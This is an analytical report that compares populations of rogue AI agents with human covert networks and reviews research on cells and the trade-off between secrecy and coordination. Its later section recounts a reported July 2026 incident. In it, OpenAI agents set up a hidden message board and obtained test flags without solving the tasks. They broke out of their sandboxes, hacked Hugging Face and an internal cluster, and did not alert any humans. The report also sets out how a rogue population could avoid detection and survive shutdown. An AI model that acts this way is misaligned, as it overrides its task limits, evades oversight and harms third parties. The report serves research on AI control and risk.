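# Containing Decentralized Populations of Rogue AI Agents: What Covert Network Research Shows

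## Rogue AI agents, covert networks and why they are compared

A rogue agent is an AI agent that acts against the intent of the people responsible for it and outside their effective control. Researchers concerned about rogue agents worry most about large populations that copy themselves, divide up work and have no leader whose removal would stop the rest. Armies, police forces and intelligence services have spent decades fighting similarly organized groups of people, such as insurgencies, terrorist organizations and drug rings, and social scientists have studied which methods worked against them and which failed. This report covers how much of that experience applies to software.

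The question became practical in July 2026. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had placed in separate test environments communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Not everyone accepts the word "rogue" for this episode. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objected that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the episode negligence. Both may be right, but the definition above still fits because it doesn't require the AI to have a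 private agenda. An agent that breaks into another company's servers to pass a test is pursuing a goal people gave it, by means nobody at OpenAI wanted. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20, a week after the main intrusion.

### Models, weights, instances and agents

A large language model is stored in a file as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and further training shapes how it behaves. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model, even without its maker's permission.

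An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and memory. A company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once, but an instance has no information about what the others are doing unless something connects them.

An agent is an instance that can act. A surrounding program, usually called a harness or scaffold, repeatedly passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, feeds back the results and prompts the model for the next step. OpenAI distinguishes these terms in its technical report on the July incident, for example by describing an instance "harnessed as an agent". The distinction is useful because agents do not have to share weights to work together, and those that posted on the same message board ran on two different models, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol.

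A single agent usually runs on three separate computers, or groups of computers. One holds the weights and produces the text, another runs the harness, and a third, the sandbox, carries out the agent's commands in what should be an isolated environment. An agent that gets out of its sandbox has escaped only the third machine. The weights are still on the first, which companies guard much more closely because a stolen copy of the weights would be worth a great deal to a competitor.

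### Two kinds of population

The population is all the rogue instances active at a given time, whether or not they are in contact. It is decentralized if losing any one instance would not stop the others.

That test covers only the instances, so a population can pass it and still depend on one message board, bank account or company. The most important dependence is on the weights, and it separates two kinds of population that call for quite different responses.

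A self-hosted population holds its own copy of the weights and runs it on machines it has rented, bought or hijacked. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told ABC News that an agent could find an outside provider of computing power and run there, where its original developer could no longer switch it off. Either the agent would pay its own bill, or the people paying would not know it was there. Aguirre said it could then spread by hacking more hardware or finding money.

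A very large model is hard to copy and run elsewhere because of its size. In a 2024 forum discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, guessed that the compressed weights of such a model might take up five terabytes. At that size, they would need eight to twelve servers, each with eight high-end chips, to fit in memory. Smaller models are easy to move, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a test in which agents copied their own weights onto machines they had hacked.

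Each agent in a provider-dependent population sends requests over the internet to a company's model and pays by use, without ever handling the model's weights. The agent consists of a harness, which is often free to download, and a few text files that hold its instructions, its character and its notes on what it has done. To reproduce, it puts these files on another rented machine and arranges access to a model. Writers on AI safety call an agent that spreads in this way a "personality self-replicator". This takes far less skill than stealing weights and running them, so less capable agents could do it.

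Relying on a model that a company runs also leaves the agent exposed, because the company sees every request and can refuse to answer. OpenAI used this control in July 2026, when it stopped training and running the research model mainly responsible and moved the model's weights into restricted storage.

An agent that one company cuts off could turn to another company, use stolen credentials, or switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In the last case it becomes a self-hosted agent. The effectiveness of cutting an agent off therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind those that companies keep private. When personality self-replicators were first discussed, one reason for calm was that open models were poor at long tasks, which left a small number of companies able to intervene. That reason is weakening. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*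 (2026) warned that many models from outside the company, including open-source ones, would soon match the capabilities its agents had shown.

### What rogue agents have done so far

News reports have used "escaped" for events that have little in common. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Oliver Sourbut, October 9, 2026) separates four types.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorized access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Sourbut treats it as an old problem that AI agents can now cause too. By his figure, criminals, worms and phishing already cost the world trillions of dollars a year, and defenders mostly cope by finding and patching weaknesses at least as fast as attackers find them. Breaking out means leaving the environment where the developer meant to confine the agent. The July agents broke out of OpenAI's sandbox and into Hugging Face.

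The other two types were still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote, though "perhaps nearby". In full escape, the situation Aguirre described, the AI runs where its developer cannot reach it. In insider infiltration, the AI works against an organization from a position inside it. This last type is not clearly defined. For example, on July 19 OpenAI's agents gained administrator powers over one of the company's own research clusters. This gave them considerable inside access, but they got it by hacking, and nobody had entrusted them with it.

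The count does not seem to have changed in the following weeks. At the end of November, Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's headlines into four kinds: agents that exploited weaknesses in their containment (the OpenAI case), a badly configured evaluation involving Anthropic and the firm Irregular, a flaw in how the coding tool Cursor handed trust to its host machine, and a controlled study by Anthropic that used a decoy. None of these is a full escape. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the source is a personal blog aimed at school technology offices and an AI that had escaped competently would not be in the headlines.

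By late 2026, no one had seen the kind of population that is compared with insurgents, in which rogue agents host themselves across many machines. Agents had been seen coordinating while a company still held their weights, and copying themselves in tests.

### Covert networks and leaderless resistance

A covert network is a group of people who must coordinate while hiding from an opponent. These requirements conflict because every message, meeting and payment that helps members work together also gives the opponent something to find. Many covert networks respond by dividing into cells, small units whose members know one another but few people outside the unit, so that a captured member can betray only a few others.

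In a leaderless network, members or cells act on shared aims without orders from any center. A network can be divided into cells and still have central leadership. The cells of clandestine Communist parties, for example, took orders from a central committee.

The best-known statement of that doctrine is *Leaderless Resistance*, an essay that Louis Beam, a Texas Ku Klux Klan leader, wrote in 1983 and republished in 1992. Beam credited the idea to Ulius Louis Amoss, a former American intelligence officer who had proposed it as a way to resist a Communist takeover of the United States. The essay starts with the weakness of the pyramid, the usual form of organization, with a leader at the top and ranks below. One informer in a pyramid can expose everyone above and below, and Beam thought the American government could easily place informers. He thought Communist-style cells would not work for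 his movement either, because they needed direction and money from a center that he did not have.

Beam proposed doing away with the center instead. Individuals and tiny "phantom cells" would act on their own judgment and report to nobody. He argued that they would tend to react alike without orders, because they shared an outlook and heard the same public news.

Beam's essay is advocacy. He cited no movements that had won this way, and he recommended the form partly because his own side was too weak and too thoroughly infiltrated for any other. But he did specify that, in place of command, a leaderless network needs members who already agree and a source of information they can all see. Instances of a single model start with much of that agreement because they run on the same weights.

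### How the comparison arose

The comparison entered the discussion of AI risk through an argument posted on a web forum on May 31, 2024, titled *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024). Charbel-Raphael Segerie, of the French Center for AI Safety in Paris, warned that people were neglecting AI systems able to copy themselves, pay for their own computing and adapt to attempts to stop them, and compared such a system to an endemic virus. The worry was that these systems could multiply exponentially. If a chip costs a dollar an hour to rent, an agent that can reliably earn more than that can pay for itself and then for a copy, and each copy can do the same until something limits the growth.

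The researcher Richard Ngo replied that the threat was overrated, at least for AI of roughly human ability. He argued that such agents would live on the fringes of society, constantly fending off attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories with a fraction of the computing power. Ngo also wrote that "the more labor they have, the more detectable they are", and that a population spending millions of dollars would draw the same attention as any large criminal organization.

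Hjalmar Wijk, replying to Ngo in the same discussion, introduced the comparison with insurgents. Wijk wrote that agents with money would still face three problems: getting chips, setting them up, and avoiding the people who want to shut the operation down. Wijk thought the first two were manageable because many untracked chips were in circulation, many sellers asked few questions, and agents could hire people to buy for them. For the third, Wijk imagined the population working as "dozens or hundreds of separate 'cells'", each with enough labor to devise its own security, so that one cell's mistake would not expose the others. Wijk added that insurgent groups and hacker networks had historically been very hard to eliminate completely, even for opponents who spent heavily.

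The historical part of Wijk's argument is a single sentence, which names no insurgency and does not count how many survived and how many failed. Networks that the police break up within a month rarely become famous, so the well-known examples can overstate how often such networks survive. Wijk claimed only that rogue AI of about human level might be difficult to shut down fully, even if the world made a concerted effort. The argument was not meant to imply that rogue agents could take even five percent of the world's chips or seize power, or that they should be anyone's main worry.

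In November 2024 METR, the AI evaluation organization where Wijk works, published a fuller version as *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. METR broke the danger into stages. First, the weights spread beyond their developer's control because the developer publishes them, somebody steals them, or the AI copies itself out. Agents running on those weights then earn or steal money and use it to get computing power, which lets them run more agents. Finally, the population becomes large and survives attempts to shut it down by spreading over a decentralized network of hidden computing clusters. METR found no decisive barrier to this.

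Breaking the scenario into stages shows where an opponent might intervene, which the analogy alone does not. It also shows how much has to go right for the agents. The comparison with covert networks applies mainly to the last stage, after the population exists.

Two years later, Wijk and Greenblatt, who had taken part in the same forum discussion, examined a real case. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises with Ajeya Cotra of METR, and the three published their account of the July agents on August 26, 2026.

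### A human member and an instance

Research on covert networks assumes that their members are people, but an AI instance differs from a person in at least four ways.

The first difference is that AI agents can be copied. A covert human network has to find a recruit, decide whether to trust them and teach them the work. But anyone who holds a model's weights can start another instance as soon as a machine is free to run it, and the new instance has all the skills of the old one.

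People and AI agents also differ in how they remember. People forget some of what they know and cannot pass on all of the rest. An AI instance has the general knowledge in its weights, the text in its current context and any files it can read. When it stops, anything it learned while running and did not write down is lost. Another instance can take up its written notes without loss, and so can an investigator who obtains the disk. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication among its agents often began when one agent left a note or file in an outside system as a form of memory and others came across it.

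Human members of covert networks fear prison, injury and death, and they have families. An opponent can stop or delete an AI instance but cannot imprison it or threaten its family. Models may well act to avoid shutdown in some circumstances, but whether a particular model does so has to be tested, and the behavior should not be assumed to work like a person's fear.

AI agents also differ from human fugitives in their dependence on computing power. A fugitive can hide in a farmhouse for a year on very little, but a running instance of an agent needs chips, electricity and usually a network connection, and it stops as soon as it loses them. Its files can stay on a disk indefinitely without power or a connection.

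### Containment and eradication

Ngo and Wijk disagreed less than their tone suggested. Ngo doubted that rogue agents could grow large and stay hidden. Wijk doubted that anyone could get rid of the last of them, but conceded in the same comment that limiting their scale was "certainly possible". Their claims concern two different goals, containment and eradication. Containment means stopping a population from growing and doing harm, even if some instances survive. Eradication means removing every instance and every stored copy from which the population could restart.

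Segerie argued that a model people had shared over file-sharing networks would be impossible to delete. Rebooting every large cloud provider would not be enough to eradicate a rogue agent, he wrote, because it could lie dormant on private computers and "only needs to persist in one place to spread again".

The methods that might reach every copy are drastic. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), a Vox article, describes three that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, considered: building a "hunter-killer" AI to destroy the rogue one, shutting down parts of the global internet, and setting off a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere so its electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics below. All three might fail, and they would do serious damage to everyone else.

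Eradication hardly makes sense as a goal for a self-hosted population running on an open-weight model, because it would mean deleting a file that many people hold lawfully. A provider-dependent population is much easier to stop, since a company can cut off every instance that calls its model, but it may be no easier to eradicate. That would mean deleting a few small text files that could be on any computer in the world, and the agents they describe could start again as soon as one of them found a model it could use.

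## How covert networks trade secrecy against coordination

In a covert network, coordinating conflicts with hiding. Criminologists call this the trade-off between efficiency and security, and they study it through the links between members, meaning any channels for messages, money or goods. A link is risky even when nobody notices the traffic on it, because an opponent who has caught one member can follow the link to the other.

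Some of the best early evidence comes from American makers of heavy electrical equipment, including General Electric and Westinghouse, that secretly fixed prices in the 1950s. Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner (1993) reconstructed three of the conspiracies, covering switchgear, transformers and turbines. According to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*, they started from a standard idea about lawful businesses, that decentralization works best for complicated work and hierarchy for routine work. The price-fixers did the reverse. The turbine conspiracy involved the most information and was the most centralized, while the simpler switchgear and transformer conspiracies had a looser, two-tier structure.

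Baker and Faulkner also examined who was found guilty. Being central to a conspiracy raised the risk most, which fits the idea that links expose people. Belonging to a decentralized conspiracy came second, which counts against the assumption that having no center makes a network safe. A likely reason is that without a center, more people have to deal directly with their competitors, so more people can testify against them. The evidence is limited to three conspiracies in one industry, all of which were eventually caught.

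### The September 11 hijackers

Network researchers measure a member's position in several ways, including degree and betweenness. Degree is the number of other members a person is directly linked to. Betweenness is the share of the shortest paths between other members that run through that person. A courier who knows only two people has a low degree but can have a high betweenness if those two people belong to cells with no other link to each other.

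In *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells*, Krebs (2002) used newspaper reports to map the network of the nineteen September 11 hijackers. Krebs began with ties the men had formed by living or learning together, which linked only 16% of the possible pairs. The average path between two hijackers was 4.75 steps, very long for such a small group, and many men on the same flight were more than two steps apart. In a video found in Afghanistan, Osama bin Laden said that "those who were trained to fly didn't know the others."

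Members of a network that sparse would struggle to organize anything. The hijackers got around this by holding occasional meetings, including one in Las Vegas, that briefly linked distant parts of the group. When Krebs added six such links to the map, the average path fell to 2.79 steps. (The paper's figures for individual hijackers average only about 3.5 steps before and 2.6 after, which would make the drop about a quarter instead of over 40%.) After the meetings, the hijackers stopped using these links. So a covert network can stay sparse most of the time and become dense when its members need to settle something, though Krebs thought it was also easiest to discover in those active periods.

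Krebs then added the hijackers' known accomplices, for a total of 37 people. Mohamed Atta, the ringleader, had the highest degree, with direct links to 15 of the other 36. Nawaf Alhazmi had only ten but scored slightly higher on betweenness, at 0.334 against Atta's 0.318. *Run the program, join the dots and find the terrorist*, Connor's newspaper article about the same research, instead ranks Atta first on both measures. Krebs warned that finding one more conspirator or tie could change who ranked first. Missing ties also make a network look sparser than it was, and a map drawn from press reports is bound to miss some.

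### Do criminals and terrorists choose differently?

Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit (2007) argued that a network's goal determines how it balances secrecy against coordination. Drug traffickers want to be paid soon and often, so they have to communicate frequently, even though this makes them easier to detect. Terrorists may spend years preparing a single attack and can go long periods without contact. The key variable in this theory is "time-to-task", the interval between one action and the next.

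The theory is plausible, but it was based on only one network of each type, and later cases have not supported it well. According to *Emerging Trends in Social Network Analysis of Terrorism and Counterterrorism*, 43% of the possible ties existed among the 17 members of the Jemaah Islamiyah cell that bombed a nightclub in Bali in 2002. That is more than two and a half times the figure for the hijackers, although the theory predicts that such a cell would be sparse. Ünal (2019) compared drug networks with narco-terrorist networks in Turkey and found no systematic difference in structure. Manzi and Calderoni (2026), in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, conclude that the evidence does not consistently support a divide between terrorists and criminals.

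Pressure from the opponent may matter more than the network's goal. Manzi and Calderoni simulated a drug-trafficking organization, based on a police investigation of a Camorra group in Naples, for five simulated years under different patterns of arrests. Groups organized for efficiency did better when arrests were light. Groups organized for security were more likely to survive as arrests grew heavier, partly because they were less exposed and the police reached them later. Real networks also seem to shift toward security under pressure. *Come at the king, you best not miss* follows a drug network that the police kept watching for a year after arresting a key player. Its members moved toward security while continuing to do business.

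The reverse can happen when a group feels safe. *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism*, a review by Chuang and D'Orsogna (2019), reports that the cells behind the Madrid bombings and several attacks in Southeast Asia grew denser as the attacks approached and did little to rearrange themselves for secrecy. One explanation is that people preparing an attack would rather spend their time and effort on it than on rearranging old relationships. Some researchers have proposed that authorities encourage a false sense of security, let the connections multiply, and then arrest everyone at once.

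### A model of the trade-off

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, asked which arrangement of links best balances information and secrecy. They scored each possible network on both and multiplied the two scores.

The information score is the number of pairs of members divided by the total number of steps between them, taking the shortest route for each pair. It equals 1 if everyone is directly linked to everyone else and falls as messages have to pass through more people.

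The secrecy score is the average share of a network that stays unexposed when an opponent finds one member at random and then discovers each of that member's contacts with probability *p*. In a network of *n* people, finding a member with *d* contacts leaves an average share of (*n* − 1 − *pd*)/*n* unexposed, and the score is the mean of this share over all members.

Suppose a network has five people and *p* is 1, so that catching someone exposes all of that person's contacts. In a star, the person in the center is linked to each of the other four, who are not linked to one another. If the opponent finds the center, nobody is left. If the opponent finds one of the outer four, that person and the center are exposed, and three-fifths of the network survives. The average surviving share is (0 + 4 × 0.6) / 5, or 0.48. Of the ten pairs, four are one step apart and six are two steps apart, for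 a total of 16 steps, so the information score is 10/16, or about 0.63. The product of the average surviving share and the information score is 0.30.

The same arithmetic gives these scores for other arrangements of five people. In the last column, the opponent is more likely to find members with more links.

| Arrangement | Links | Secrecy | Information | Product | Product if links attract attention |
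|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 4 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Ring | 5 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Line | 4 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When every member is equally likely to be found, secrecy depends only on the number of links. In a network of five people, a star and a line each use four links, the fewest that can connect everyone, so they are equally secret. The star balances secrecy and coordination better because no two members are more than two steps apart. A ring has a fifth link, which reduces secrecy more than it improves the flow of information.

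Lower values of *p* favor more links, because people whose contacts are hard to trace can talk freely. If *p* falls below one half, linking everyone to everyone works better than the star. The formula gives the same threshold for a network of any size.

In the star, the other four people are linked only to the center, so removing the center leaves them unable to reach each other, whereas removing anyone from the ring leaves the other four connected in a line. The star still scores well because an opponent who picks a person at random has only a one in five chance of picking the center.

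Someone who talks to everybody is easier for investigators to notice, so Lindelauf and colleagues also tried a version in which a member's chance of being found rises with their number of direct contacts. With five people, the star's score then drops to 0.23, below the ring's 0.27. For larger networks, the best arrangements in this version are reinforced rings, wheels and clusters of cells. A follow-up, *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption*, found that networks balanced in this way also hold up well when the authorities target their best-connected members.

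The model makes an important simplification by assuming that the opponent stops after a single round, so exposed contacts never lead to their own contacts. If police kept going and *p* were 1, they would expose every member of any connected network. The model best describes an opponent who gets one round of exposures before everyone else scatters.

Chuang and D'Orsogna also describe a limit on the size of groups in which everyone is linked to everyone, where catching one member exposes all of them. If an opponent has probability *p* of detecting any given link, such a group will probably be discovered once it has about 1/(2*p*²) members. Doubling *p* therefore cuts the safe size to a quarter, from 50 people when *p* is 10% to about 12 when *p* is 20%.

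### Trust from earlier ties

Covert networks can get by on little communication partly because their members already know each other. Many of the September 11 hijackers had been at school together or trained together in Afghanistan, and some were relatives. Krebs found that these strong ties were mostly dormant while the men were in the United States, which made the ties almost invisible. Investigators saw how dense they were only after the attacks, when intelligence arrived from Germany and other countries.

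This pattern extends well beyond one plot. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, used the biographies of 366 participants in what he called the global Salafi network to trace their ties of kinship, friendship, religion and work. Someone who has known another man for ten years doesn't need to check up on him every week and has a fair idea of what he will do under pressure. Old ties replace many of the reports and orders used in an ordinary organization, so members can coordinate with less communication.

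Old friendships are scarce and take years to form, so a network that relies on them grows slowly or has to start trusting strangers. They also give investigators who have one member's name a way to look for others, such as by checking who that person went to school with.

### What leaderlessness costs

Friends who trust each other won't necessarily do what a distant leader wants, a problem Jacob Shapiro examines in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013). Leaders usually want violence that serves a political purpose, and they want their money spent on it. Operatives may prefer more violence or other targets, and some keep the money. To control them, leaders need reports, accounts and rules, which is why some covert groups have kept payrolls and asked for receipts. But an opponent can capture these messages and documents. In Shapiro's account, leaders give up some control when the danger of being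 caught rises and take it back when the danger falls.

A leaderless network gives up the most coordination for secrecy. It has no reports to intercept, but it also has no one to train or discipline its members. A cell with no outside contacts has to teach itself, and the September 11 plot is hard to imagine without the camps in Afghanistan and the accomplices who, as Krebs notes, supplied money and skills. Nor can anyone stop a cell from attacking a target that turns the movement's own supporters against it.

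Groups within a covert network can also come to pursue different strategies. Chuang and D'Orsogna describe how al-Qaeda, under pressure after 2001, gave up its corporate style of command and encouraged affiliates to act independently. One of those affiliates grew into ISIS, which became one of al-Qaeda's strongest rivals.

Scholars argued bitterly over how far al-Qaeda had decentralized. In *Leaderless Jihad* (2008), Sageman argued that the main threat now came from small groups of friends who had radicalized themselves and had little or no connection to al-Qaeda's leadership. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University, attacked the book in *Foreign Affairs* that year, arguing that the leadership had regrouped in Pakistan and was still directing serious plots, and that governments would be making a dangerous mistake if they dismissed it. The dispute had large practical consequences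 because Sageman's view favored spending more on local policing, while Hoffman's favored spending more on pursuing al-Qaeda's leaders.

In *Success, Lethality, and Cell Structure Across the Dimensions of Al Qaeda*, Helfstein and Wright (2011) later found that plots tied to al-Qaeda's senior leadership succeeded half of the time, the lowest rate of any group they examined. Even plots by people with no direct connection to the organization succeeded more often. This weakens the claim that amateurs mostly fail, but it doesn't settle the dispute in Sageman's favor. The leadership may have attempted harder attacks against better-guarded targets, and a success rate counts a small attack the same as a huge one.

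### Which of these costs an AI instance bears

No one has measured the tradeoff between secrecy and coordination in a population of rogue AI agents, so most claims about it are inferred from how AI instances work.

Training a new copy should take almost no effort, since it starts with all the skills of the old one. The pilots among the hijackers were valuable targets because they had skills the others lacked. No copy has skills the other copies lack, although one may hold a password or notes that the others need.

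It is less clear whether copies of a model can trust each other. Copies have similar dispositions, so an instance that knows it is dealing with a copy can make a good guess about how the other will act. Old friendships give human conspirators much of the same ability, but a human can also recognize a friend's face. An instance reading a message usually sees only text, and has no simple way to know whether a copy of itself, a different model or an investigator wrote it.

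Shapiro's control problem should also shrink if instances start with the same aims and none of them is skimming money. It probably wouldn't disappear, because each instance has its own task, context and notes, and two copies that have spent weeks on different work may end up pursuing different aims. Copies that share aims can also fail to coordinate. If a thousand copies reason alike and cannot communicate, they may all choose the same job and leave the others undone. To divide up work, they need some way to behave differently from one another, usually a message or a shared plan.

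Research on ordinary agent teams gives some support to this caution. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined records of systems in which several agents played different roles in a joint task, and sorted the failures into fourteen types. Although the agents in a system typically ran on the same model, some failures arose between them. Agents withheld information that others needed, ignored what another agent had told them, or did not ask when something was unclear. The study is only a rough test, however, because the models were much weaker than those of late 2026 and none of the teams was trying to hide.

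The arithmetic about group size also applies, at least roughly, to AI agents that communicate with each other. If a thousand instances all exchanged messages directly, an opponent who could detect a little over 2% of the links would probably discover the group. Instances can produce far more messages than people, and computers tend to log them. A large population of agents would therefore have much the same reason as a human network to split into cells.

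Splitting into cells may protect copies of an AI agent less than it protects people, because the copies resemble each other. When police catch one member of a human cell, they learn little that would help them recognize strangers in other cells. But a company that catches one rogue instance using its model may find a distinctive pattern in the requests, and can then search its records for that pattern to find other instances, even if they never communicated with the first.

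The Lindelauf model omits this, but it is easy to add. Let *q* be the chance that catching one instance allows an opponent to recognize any other instance by resemblance alone. Every secrecy score is then multiplied by 1 − *q*. If *q* is one half, the star's product falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and the ring's from 0.27 to 0.13. The ranking stays the same, but when *q* reaches 1, no arrangement of links gives any protection. The value of *q* in practice is unknown. It should be higher for agents that depend on one company's model, since that company sees all their requests, than for agents running on scattered machines of their own.

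A population could lower *q* by using several different models. Its members would then have less in common and would have to work harder to learn what the others could do and whether to rely on them.

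## The 1,200 OpenAI agents that coordinated on a message board in July 2026

The July 2026 case is a partial test of these inferences about how copies of a model would organize themselves, because investigators could read the agents' messages and much of their written reasoning.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each had to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves the attack worked. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and meant to keep them unaware of each other.

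Many of the tasks had no solution. The test's creators estimate that the specified weakness is useless in 30% to 40% of them, and OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents with those tasks rarely gave up, and some had enough budget to spend days looking for another way in. All the sandboxes could reach one shared service, an internal store of software packages, and agents exploring it found that they could leave text there for others to read. The unsolved 198 made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the resulting message board.

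Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra counted 1,188 messages from 53 agents within three hours of the first message. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Those agents were fewer than one in ten of the agents OpenAI had launched, so the group was mostly stuck agents. About 95% of the group ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had obtained the flag by the wrong route. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have scored perfectly by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the imagined grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly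 hoping to learn how it worked. The agents were instances of the same model and had drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same paper. Their similarity made it easy for them to cooperate, but it also seems to have kept them from correcting the mistake.

About 700 agents joined the attack, which lasted from July 11 to July 13. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the server processes that handle datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

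### How order arose without a command

The agents developed the board's rules on their own. They chose their own names, usually based on their tasks, and began labeling messages as questions, answers or results. The investigators at first doubted that each name always belonged to the same agent, but when they traced messages to the agents that sent them, they found that it usually did.

Other customs took several attempts to catch on. On the evening of July 9, one agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, and announced it on the board, but no one ever used it. About five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, created its own mailbox because the main list had grown too long, and a few agents wrote to it. The next day another agent looked in someone's mailbox and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries. By the end of July 13, agents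 had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

Agents that shared a file or a tool could name an owner for it, post HOLD to ask others to leave it alone, or announce a plan and wait to see if anyone replied VETO. In one team, only the owner of one file could change it. The file disappeared, and the owner did not answer. A teammate with a spare copy checked how long another agent had waited in a similar case, posted a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and left the file alone.

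Agents could also restrain the group by vetoing a proposal. One agent found that it could send email from a machine the agents had broken into, and asked whether it should email a researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (tricking a person), and the first dropped the idea.

These rules did not always work. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Another posted a HOLD on some shared code, then found that someone had changed it anyway.

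For four days the agents could not check who had written a message. At about 07:00 UTC on July 13, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as someone else and set off an action by mistake. Agents then began signing messages cryptographically. An agent publishes a public key and signs with a matching key that it keeps secret, so that readers can check that the same author wrote each message. The first public key appeared at 07:33, and at least 19 agents had posted one by 09:51. Together they signed 429 messages that day.

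Signatures only partly establish who wrote a message. They link it to whoever first claimed a name with that key, without revealing who that was. An investigator who joined under a new name could therefore have signed messages like everyone else. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Instructions made up a small part of the traffic. By an automated count, about 3,800 messages gave instructions, such as holds, vetoes, plans and assignments, while more than 37,000 shared information or ideas and 19,000 asked for something.

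### Coordinators and the work they assigned

The board's founder opened it to ask for help with an impossible task. About ten hours later, a new agent introduced itself, said it had the same task and a much larger budget, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent them as a compressed file. The new agent became the main early coordinator and posted hundreds of assignments to particular agents.

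The successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and fell to about 5% by July 11, as other coordinators became busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the successor.

It could not enforce any of this. Agents may have complied partly because OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams, with one agent handing out tasks to others. They may also have complied because the assignments were useful. The successor's reasoning mentioned "too many duplicate efforts", an expected problem among copies that think alike.

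The attack on Hugging Face had its own coordinators, who steered agents into separate "lanes" of work, but orders do not explain most of the recruitment. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, while 25 gave an assignment or a division of labor as a reason, with some agents counted in both groups. After one agent reported a way into Hugging Face's data, the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. Beam had expected leaderless cells to act alike, much like this.

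The agents' connections were more centralized than their leadership. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the package store were on this one board. No single agent was nearly as important, so the main hub was a shared tool rather than a member. Greenblatt's report gives no degree or betweenness figures for individual agents, but someone could calculate them from the investigators' data, which match many messages to their writers and readers.

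### Members that sacrificed their own runs

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk failing its own test. The successor appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to volunteer. On July 9, one volunteer said it would report back after trying something that might crash it. It never posted again, and within ten minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment. A later organizer told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath".

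Recruiters also pressured other agents. One recruiter reminded a reluctant agent of its promise and argued that the agent's score was already lost, while the results could save hundreds of others. The agent wrote that its instinct was not to throw away its remaining budget, but it apparently decided to keep its promise.

Most of the volunteers quoted in the report had little to lose, so their volunteering is weaker evidence of extraordinary loyalty than it may seem. They believed that seeing the flag had already spoiled their chances, so they thought they would lose almost nothing by giving up the rest of the run. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared to carry it out, but withdrew minutes before finishing because it estimated that the danger to its own score outweighed the benefit.

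The investigators noticed no agents free-riding, or leaving the shared work to others while doing their own. This fits the expectation that copies with similar aims would give a coordinator less trouble than Shapiro's operatives gave their leaders. But the test is limited because the agents had no money to steal and the largest group worked together for only about four days.

Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Far more continued, and one explained, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

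None of the agents tried to warn a human. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. A few raised the alarm on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. Informers were the danger Beam most wanted to protect a movement against, but this group apparently had no informers even though it had no protection against them.

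### Four interruptions

Four events disrupted the group or replaced its members, and they can serve as rough natural experiments.

Agents in training began leaving each other notes in the package store on May 12, when one wrote: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On July 4 their traffic overloaded the store. After finding that someone had gained administrator powers, OpenAI's staff took the store offline. On July 6 they switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages. New agents began running on the evening of July 7. By 16:01 UTC the next day, some of them had started a message board in a different part of the store. A few hours later the founder, unaware of that board, started the one that became the main board.

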